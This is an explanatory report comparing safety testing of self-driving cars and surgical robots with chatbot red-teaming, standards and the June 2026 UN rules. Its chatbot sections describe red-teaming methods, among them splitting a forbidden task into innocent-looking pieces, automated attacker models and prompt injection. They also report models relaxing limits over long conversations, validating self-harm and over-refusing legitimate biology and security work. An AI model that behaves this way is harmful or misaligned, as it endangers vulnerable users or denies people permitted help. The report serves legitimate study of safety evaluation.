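# Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles and Surgical Robots Compared with Chatbot Safety Testing

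## What is being tested: vehicles, surgical robots and chatbots

Safety evaluation assesses whether a product is safe enough for people to use. For cars and medical devices, it is a branch of engineering with its own vocabulary, standards and regulators. Engineers state where and how a machine will work, look for ways it could hurt someone, decide how much risk is tolerable, gather evidence, and keep monitoring the machine after it enters service. Developers of chatbots, which use a large language model to answer typed requests, rely mainly on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model produce something harmful.

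The software inside vehicles and surgical robots is becoming more like the software behind chatbots. A conventional self-driving car runs a chain of programs that sense the surroundings, work out the car's position, plan a path and issue commands to the steering and brakes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers test such cars, also covers designs in which one learned model replaces part or all of that chain, and others that incorporate models trained on images and text together. Whether the same tests suffice for vehicles, surgical robots and chatbots depends on what the software controls.

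### Hazard, harm and risk

A harm is an injury or damage, such as a driver's broken neck or a perforated bowel. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason or an electrically heated instrument resting against the wrong tissue. Neither hazard necessarily causes harm, since the road behind the car may be empty and the surgeon may pull the instrument away in time.

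Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Needless braking in a car park is low risk even if it happens every week, because the worst likely result is a dented bumper. The same fault at 120 km/h with a lorry close behind is high risk even if it is rare. Similarly, a surgical robot arm that occasionally bumps the patient's shoulder may leave a bruise, while one that very rarely nicks an artery can kill the patient.

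Protective measures lower a risk but rarely remove it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. A car with good sensors and strong brakes will still hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van within the car's stopping distance. A bone-cutting robot with a force limit and an emergency stop may still cut slightly off its plan if the patient's leg shifts by less than the robot's sensors can detect.

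These risks are hard to assess until someone has specified where the machine will work. For a driving system, this specification is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system should function, such as the mapped streets of one city, below 70 km/h, in daylight and without snow. The medical counterpart is the intended use, which specifies the procedure, patients, users and setting. A surgical robot's intended use might be knee replacement in adults, by surgeons trained on that model, in a hospital operating theatre. Evidence that the robot is safe for knee replacement does not show that it is safe for spinal surgery.

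### Levels of autonomy

An assessor also needs to know how much of the task the human keeps, because that determines who has to catch a mistake. For road vehicles, the common scale comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the field as J3016. Surgery has no scale of the same standing. The usual starting point is *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial by roboticists and clinicians that proposed six levels for medical robots, modelled on the driving levels.

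| Level | Driving (SAE International) | Surgery (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation: the human does all the driving. | No autonomy: the robot follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps scaling the movements down. |
| 1 | Driver assistance: the system handles steering or speed, but not both. | Robot assistance: the robot gives mechanical guidance, for example by resisting movement into a forbidden zone, while the surgeon keeps continuous control. |
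| 2 | Partial automation: the system handles steering and speed while the driver watches the road. | Task autonomy: the surgeon starts a task, such as a row of stitches along a marked line, and the robot carries it out under the surgeon's eye. |
| 3 | Conditional automation: the system does all the driving within its ODD, and a human must take over when it asks. | Conditional autonomy: the robot generates plans, and the surgeon chooses or approves one. |
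| 4 | High automation: the system does all the driving within its ODD and can bring itself to a safe stop without help. | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision. |
| 5 | Full automation: as Level 4, with no ODD limits. | Full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation with no human. |

The driving levels depend on the roles the designers intended. SAE International points out that a driver who ignores the road while cruise control manages the speed is still the driver, though a negligent one. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level because it intervenes only briefly and leaves the driving to the human.

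Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in 2021 for a Level 3 system that drives in slow motorway traffic. Waymo's driverless taxis are the standard example of Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them to explain why Level 5 remains hard to reach.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for testing. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), which applies the driving scale to computer systems in general, attributes this step to "fall-back ownership" rather than driving skill, because a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe state with no human available. A Level 3 car relies on a person becoming aware of the situation in time, so assessors must test that person as well as the machine. At Level 4, they test the car's own ability to stop somewhere safe instead of the person's response.

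SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that the 2021 revision clarified this boundary and added terms for remote support. Control-room staff can advise a stuck taxi about a blocked street without becoming its driver, but someone who steers it remotely is driving. A successor, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been in preparation since August 2023 and was still a committee draft in May 2026. In August 2026 the German standards publisher DIN Media still listed SAE International's 2021 text as current.

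In J3016, "automated driving system" (ADS) means Levels 3 to 5 only, as *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) explains, and this report uses the term the same way. Other writers use it more broadly; *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, for example, includes driver-assistance systems, so a test result labelled ADS may concern a car with a human at the wheel.

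The levels of autonomy for surgical robots resemble those for cars, but the human's role differs. A Level 4 car needs nobody to supervise it, while a Level 4 surgical robot would still have a doctor watching it. Yang and colleagues compare such a robot to a trainee who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision. At Level 3, a driver must be ready to step in during the journey, whereas a surgeon mainly contributes by approving the plan before the cutting starts.

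### What "surgical assistant" covers

People use the phrase "surgical assistant" for several different products. The most familiar is a robot that a surgeon steers from a console, such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, whose arms move only as the surgeon's hands do. Image-guided navigation software tracks the instruments and shows their position on the patient's scan. It moves nothing, but it can still cause harm if it shows the wrong position and the surgeon believes it. Other robots carry out a single step by themselves once a surgeon has approved it. Research groups are working on robots that would perform many steps in sequence. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research.

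Surgeon-steered robots dominate the market. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 database records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale between 2015 and 2023, including older robots that gained new clearances in that period. They graded each robot's autonomy on their own scale, which is close to Yang's but starts at Level 1.

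| Level | Robots | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | da Vinci, under the surgeon's continuous control |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | TSolution One, which plans a joint operation for the individual patient and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | None |

One of the other two Level 3 robots takes prostate biopsies, and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared all three between 2011 and 2015, and no new robot reached Level 3, the highest level in the count, in the next eight years. The count stops in December 2023, but a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, still repeats its 86% and 6% figures.

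Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the name "robotically-assisted surgical devices", saying that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. Seven of the 49 robots do not fit that description, by Lee and colleagues' count. Manufacturers had supplied clinical test data for all three Level 3 robots and three of the four at Level 2, but for only 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

A surgical robot's autonomy level depends on who assigned it. Yang and colleagues put a surgeon-steered robot at Level 0, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 1. The disagreement over bone-milling robots is more serious. Lee and colleagues grade TSolution One at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine executes the cut as a programmed sequence. Yang's wording supports the lower grade, since Level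 4 requires the robot to make medical decisions and here the surgeon has already approved the plan.

An older approach avoids some of this trouble by replacing the single number with four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a technical report on medical equipment that divides autonomy into generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. The bone-milling robot generates and executes the plan, while the surgeon selects it and monitors the result. This description gives an assessor more information than a "3" or "4", but it omits what the robot is cutting, and Lee and colleagues caution that risk ultimately depends on the procedure.

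### How the three kinds of system differ

Assessors of cars and surgical robots evaluate a machine in the setting where it operates. The same driving software can be safe in one vehicle but dangerous in another with weaker brakes, or safe in Phoenix but dangerous in a Norwegian winter. A surgical robot's performance depends on the patient's anatomy, the theatre staff and the surgeon's training. Chatbot red-teamers usually send the model a prompt and judge the text of its reply. A general-purpose chatbot has no real equivalent of an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in, because its users may raise any subject, in any language, for any purpose. The developer can publish terms of use, but these do not confine a conversation the way a map boundary confines a driverless taxi.

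The output of an autonomous vehicle or surgical robot can injure someone directly. A driving system controls steering and braking, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in each second that its output is wrong. A surgical robot works at lower speeds and over much smaller distances, but its tool may already be inside the patient. A chatbot's text can cause harm only after someone reads it and, for example, follows bad medical advice, uses working instructions for a weapon, or sinks further into despair.

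There is nearly always a human between a chatbot's output and its effect, and that human has time to think. This protects people only when the user means well and can spot the error. When a user wants to build a weapon, the danger comes from the user. The driver of a Level 2 car has perhaps a second or two to step in, and with a Level 4 car there is no human in between. With the da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon originates every movement, while makers of Level 2 and 3 surgical robots manage risk by having the surgeon decide which automated actions the robot should carry out. That check works well against a bad plan but less well against a sudden slip in the middle of a cut.

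The damage from a crash or a surgical cut is also hard to undo. A car can often stop before things get worse, although a car stopped in a live motorway lane is itself a hazard. A surgical robot can freeze, but someone must still finish operating on the open patient, and any bone the robot has milled away cannot be put back. A developer can block a chatbot's reply before the user sees it or correct it in the next message, and often no harm results. But the developer cannot recall dangerous instructions once somebody has copied them.

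The last difference is the role of adversaries. Cars and surgical robots can injure people even when everyone involved behaves well, for example when low sun blinds a camera or smoke from a heated instrument hides a blood vessel. Attackers are also a risk, and Yang and colleagues list cybersecurity among the major issues for medical robots, but most of an assessor's work would remain without them. Chatbot red-teaming assumes that somebody is trying to make the system misbehave. This suits tests of how a chatbot responds to a user who wants help with a crime, but it is less suited to cases where a sincere user asks about a drug dose and gets a confident wrong answer.

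Part of this comparison does not hold for chatbots that act as agents. An agent is a model with access to tools, so its output can send an email, run a program or change a company's records, and this may happen without a human reading the output first. Some engineers have therefore started to borrow from the driving scale. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) grades corporate computer systems from Level 0 to Level 4. At Level 3, the software carries out acts of low or moderate importance without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to a human. At Level 4, it may also take highly critical actions if they are reversible and within a bounded domain. The scheme's equivalent of a car's safe stop is a return to an earlier stable state, which is a reasonable match for a database with a good backup but a weak one for an email that has already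 been sent.

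## How chatbots are safety-tested and what the results show

Developers of large AI models usually publish their safety tests in a system card, a long document released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers most kinds of test now in use. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is for the general public and has extra filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November.

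### The steps of a red-team evaluation

Red-teaming starts with a written policy on forbidden output, because without one testers cannot tell a failure from an acceptable answer. Anthropic tests its models against a usage policy, with prompts in 16 areas that include illegal substances, targeted violence and disordered eating. Some distinctions are narrow. Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have, but its filters block the same search in compiled software, a technique attackers use more often. If Anthropic moved that line, the number of recorded failures would change even with the same model.

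Testers also have to choose which layers of a chatbot product to attack. The layers are the model itself, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), and separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous requests or replies. An attack that works on the model alone may fail against the full product, so developers often test the model alone to find weaknesses that the other layers would hide.

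Anthropic hired outside specialists to attack Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented security flaws. Another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 manual and automated prompts. Anthropic also recruits crowd workers for adversarial testing through data-work platforms. But other models now do much of the attacking. In one test, a model without safeguards acts as a human red-teamer. It can send 400 messages, can see when a filter has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route.

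An attempt may be one message or a long conversation. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's persona, goal and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The test on covert influence campaigns has 16 such scenarios, with 10 conversations each, in which the user gradually reveals the deceptive purpose. Long conversations expose failures that don't appear in tests with single messages. The bare model gave a harmless reply to 99.3% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that might signal risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of the simulated conversations on the subject. Across several subjects, reviewers noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

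Testers then grade the results. Computer attacks are the easiest to grade because a program can check whether the attack worked. Conversations need a rubric, and the result depends on how strict it is. Anthropic grades its harmful-request test strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make the injection safer. Many such replies counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use.

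The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, ran one against Fable 5.1 using 200 questions. Half were harmful and half were dual-use, meaning the answers could serve good or bad ends. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. The overall success rate was therefore 1%.

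Deciding what counts as a successful attack can be hard. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work, in which the model had found a flaw and patched it. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into innocent-looking pieces, each of which the policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic concluded that nobody got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, and it expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. An assessor who wanted to know whether Fable 5.1 can contribute to an attack might still count those four as successes.

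Developers then fix what they can by retraining the model, rewriting the system prompt or adding filters, and test again. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, for example by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Before launch, the company added instructions to the system prompt that partly fixed the problem.

Retesting with old attacks can make a fix look more effective than it is, because the developer may have trained the model on those same attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. Half of them came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which gives some evidence that the model can resist attacks it was not trained on.

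### Harmful prompts, needless refusals and dangerous capabilities

Alongside red-teaming, developers test chatbots on fixed lists of harmful requests, most of which involve no trickery. They also include harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Anthropic ran both lists in seven languages, with no system prompt and with the one from its consumer website, claude.ai.

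| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, bare model | Same, with system prompt | Over-refusals, bare model | Same, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the harmful requests, more than ten times its failure rate with the prompt. This matters to companies that build products on the bare model, since they have to write their own safety instructions. However, every model in the table also refused more harmless requests with the system prompt than without it.

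None of these figures includes the classifiers that run in the finished product, and over-refusal scores are very different with them on. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI, an independent testing company, tested Fable 5, it met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The question sets differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a reader of the system card alone would hardly expect so many refusals. Anthropic says that misuse of biology could be catastrophic, so it accepts that its biology filters block some legitimate work. It has since loosened the cybersecurity filters, and Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive programming than Fable 5 did.

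Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same tension in tests of the model as an agent, without the production safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

Capability tests measure how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, so testers switch the safeguards off and let the model perform as well as it can. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 received 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and tried to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so breaking into a real user's computer would be harder. In biology, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make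 a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Developers use high scores on capability tests to judge how strong safeguards need to be. In safety engineering terms, these tests help estimate how severe a harm could be, while the attack success rate helps estimate one part of how likely it is. Some capability test results are unclear. When a version of the model without safeguards planned and ran simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the people it had to persuade were simulated and the test had become too easy to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

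### Why a low success rate does not stop a persistent attacker

An attacker who fails can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even a 0.1% success rate gives an attacker about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

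| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1% | 9.5% |

A thousand attempts is not many for a program that can run overnight. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,000 in 74 hours. One success may be enough if the attacker wants instructions that can be copied. The average rate describes what happens when someone makes one bad request and gives up.

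Some developers now report results over repeated attempts. OpenAI does so for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. On a set of 1,810 such attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and every scenario equally hard, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. In OpenAI's own automated test of prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of queries. Under the same assumptions, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 queries.

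Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It can overstate it because resending a prompt that a model reliably refuses does not help the attacker. If a 0.1% average comes from one scenario in a thousand in which the model always fails, an attacker interested in any of the other 999 will not succeed. The formula can understate the danger because attackers learn from refusals, which a constant *p* ignores, and share what works. Once somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak, the next person's chance of success may be close to 100%, whatever the average was before. Anthropic therefore rates a jailbreak partly by how easily others could find it and how many tasks it works on. It found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, though it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

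Developers can also limit the number of attempts by monitoring accounts as well as messages. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. This helps against a user who keeps trying from one account, but an attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts may be harder to detect.

### What the numbers support

A single successful attack proves that a failure exists, whatever the model's average score. But OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model will behave well in other settings.

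Test results can also show that it is harder to get harmful responses from one version than from another, if both were given the same test and the difference is larger than the margin of error. On single harmful requests, the bare Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (±0.73 points) and Opus 5 scored 96.34% (±0.16 points), so the decline is probably real. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, but each figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the improvement could easily be chance.

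The way developers collect attacks can also bias a comparison. A set built from attacks that once worked on an older model will nearly always make that model look worse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak set in the system card by trying to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that it expects those models to score lower.

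None of these percentages measures how often chatbots cause harm in use. Estimating that would require knowing how often people make dangerous requests, how often the full product complies, and how often someone then acts on the answer. Red-teaming covers only part of the second. OpenAI builds its standard safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Attack success rates are likewise calculated over attacks that somebody chose, unlike crash rates for driverless taxis, which are calculated over miles of ordinary driving.

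Some newer tests come closer to ordinary use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks reflect only the work of OpenAI's employees, and the company does not treat the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

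### The dispute over scope and reporting

Researchers have complained for years that the term "red-teaming" covers too many different activities. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined industry exercises and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose (which was often vague), what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the developer did with the findings. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming was useful, but argued that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Microsoft, acknowledged that many questions about how to run these exercises were still open.

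*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) still describes existing safety evaluations as fragmented. Zhao argues in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that developers have no formal way to combine red-team results with other evidence into a safety case, the structured argument for release that engineers use in other industries.

Reporting has improved in some respects. The Fable 5.1 card gives the hours, number of requests and outcome of Trajectory Labs' testing, which is enough detail for a reader to dispute Anthropic's count. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and in one capability test the model being tested also judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. Scores from different companies are rarely comparable because each company uses its own policy, prompts and graders. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that they revise their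 tests between releases, so scores from the same company are not always comparable across releases either. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's help, but they cover only a small part of chatbot safety.

The usual defence is that a chatbot's uses are open-ended, so nobody can write a complete list of its hazards and test each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking for a similar reason. Benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while red-teamers also look for new ones. In one example from the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic replaced its old test on influence campaigns, which covered activities such as creating fake accounts and bot networks, with one that also includes ordinary-looking tasks such as debugging code or sorting posts.

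A developer that cannot list every hazard has good reason to keep searching without a fixed list, but this does not excuse vague reporting. The developer can still publish its threat model, meaning who the attackers were assumed to be and what access, skill, budget and aim they had. It can also state which layers of the product were switched on and what the graders counted as a success.

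## Standards and laws for automated vehicles

Chatbot developers mostly write their own safety policies and grade their models against them. Car manufacturers also do much of their own testing, but they work with standards and laws that others have written. Standards set out engineering methods that specialists have agreed on, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them. Laws and regulations determine whether a company may sell a car or run it on public roads.

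### Five standards and the questions they answer

Four of the five main standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the fifth comes from UL Standards & Engagement, an American safety organisation.

| Question | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| What if a part or program fails? | ISO 26262 | Full international standard |
| What if nothing fails but the design is inadequate? | ISO 21448 | Full international standard |
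| What does machine learning add? | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard |
| How should a company design and validate a whole ADS? | ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Technical specification, for a field that is still changing |
| What must the safety case contain? | UL 4600 | American standard |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. For example, a memory fault might corrupt a number in the steering controller and make the motor turn the wheels when it should not. Engineers who follow the standard work out what the car would do, rate the danger, and add protection to match. They might fit a second processor that cuts the motor's power if its results differ from the first's. Cutting the power works when a driver is holding the wheel, but a Level 4 car needs a backup that can keep steering until the car has stopped. The standard also sets out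 how to write, review and test software, because programming errors can cause malfunctions too.

ISO 21448 covers danger from a car in which everything works as designed. For example, a working camera may miss a cyclist in the glare of low sun. Engineers call the low sun a triggering condition, and they call freedom from unreasonable risk of this sort the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard sorts driving situations into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

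| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have checked the situation and the car copes, for example with a stopped lorry in clear daylight. | Engineers know that the car fails, for example with a cyclist against low sun. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of the situation, but the car would cope. | Nobody has thought of the situation, and the car would fail. |

The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. Engineers can make the cyclist case safe by adding radar, which glare does not affect, or remove it from the ODD by keeping the cars off westbound roads at sunset. To find unknown unsafe situations, they look for weak points in the design, run large numbers of simulated scenarios and drive on real roads. They cannot count the unsafe situations that remain unknown, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as how rarely further driving reveals a new kind of failure.

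Chatbot red-teamers also search for unknown unsafe situations, but rare ones matter more for chatbots than for cars. A combination of weather and traffic that occurs once in a billion kilometres adds little to a car's risk, because nobody is trying to cause it. An equally obscure jailbreak can spread once somebody publishes it.

Machine learning makes failures harder to trace. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, so a reviewer has no line of code to check. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore covers data in detail, including whether the training images represent the conditions in which the car will drive and whether they are labelled correctly. A network could find 99.9% of pedestrians and still miss most of those in wheelchairs if few appeared in its training images. The document also covers safety measures around the network and monitoring after release.

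*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for Levels 3 to 5. Each standard covers one source of danger, and an assessor also needs an argument about the whole system. ISO/TS 5083 covers an automated driving system's design, verification (checking that it meets its specification) and validation (checking that it is safe in use). It also covers risk criteria, cybersecurity and monitoring after release.

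UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case, the structured argument for releasing a vehicle, has to address. These include the driving functions, the infrastructure the car relies on, the engineers' software tools and the company's safety culture. The standard does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. A manufacturer could address every topic and still have an unsafe car if its evidence were poor, but an assessor can at least use the list to see what the manufacturer has left out.

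All five documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. ISO writes standards but does not certify products. A manufacturer can judge its own conformity or pay a testing company such as TÜV SÜD for a certificate. ISO 26262 calls for a reviewer independent of the design team for the most critical parts, though the reviewer may work for the same company. Carmakers commonly write ISO 26262 into their suppliers' contracts, and manufacturers use work done to these standards as evidence when applying for approval.

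### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is a UN body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, covering Levels 3 to 5. The forum approved the same requirements under two treaties with overlapping memberships. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that members of a 1958 treaty voted unanimously for one version, UN Regulation No. 185. Thirteen members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26).

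The two versions have different legal effects. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty does not provide for this mutual recognition, and GTR 26 has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

Manufacturers must first set up a safety management system, which covers matters such as who can stop a release, how crash reports reach the engineers and how the company supervises its suppliers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes periodic internal and external audits. Manufacturers also submit a safety case, which must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within a stated ODD.

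The supporting evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their test environments are credible, for example that braking distances in the simulator match those on a wet track. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Chatbot developers face the same problem of showing that a simulation is credible when they test a model's persuasiveness on simulated people.

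After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars and report safety problems to the authorities. Each car records safety-related data in a standard format, with protection against tampering. According to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must also be able to disable an ADS remotely. The rules are also written for software that does not keep learning inside the car. If it did, the car could soon behave differently from the one the authority assessed.

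The rules contain few numbers. Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Another requirement is that the system should try to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In March 2026, Japan's delegate explained that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that catalogues vehicle regulations and their supporting papers.

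This approach avoids two weaknesses of fixed tests. A test that suits a motorway lorry would reveal little about a city taxi, and engineers can tune a car to pass a test they have seen. But the approach depends on officials who can judge a long technical argument, and the regulation's guidance for them is uneven. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that lacked matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that lacked matching requirements. A Japanese paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs covers "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

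### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. This is unlikely, since more than half of the members voted in June and all of them voted in favour.

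Some reports give an earlier date than the treaty notice for Regulation 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, for example, reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. GTR 26 has no equivalent waiting period. The June vote established GTR 26, and each country then decides what to do with it.

A guidance document will explain how to apply both versions. The forum had only an informal draft, dated 13 November, for its meeting of 16 to 20 November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for possible adoption. Some governments had wanted to finish the guidance early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their consultations. If these dates don't change, Regulation 185 will be in force for about two months before the forum can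 adopt the guidance.

### The "competent and careful" driver

An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but governments have not agreed on a single way to test this. One method is to build a mathematical model of such a driver and put the model and the ADS through the same situations. If the modelled driver avoids a crash, the ADS should too. Another is to list what a good driver does, such as keeping a safe distance and slowing near a school, and check whether the ADS does the same.

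The result can depend heavily on the driver model used for comparison. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops after about 31 metres and misses the pedestrian. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs about 43.5 metres and hits them. An ADS that hits the pedestrian therefore fails if it is compared with the first driver but passes if it is compared with the second.

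An older UN regulation, No. 157, covers automated lane keeping and includes two models of a careful driver to help decide which crashes a human could have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* found that one model did not behave like the competent and careful driver intended, while the other seemed overly careful. Neither model reflects well how urgent a situation is, and the study concluded that such models need substantial improvement before regulators use them.

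The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose the method. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises the proposed wording from July 2026, they may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no method is preferred in advance. They should explain how they apply the comparison and take national differences into account. This flexibility avoids writing a poor model into law, but two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car.

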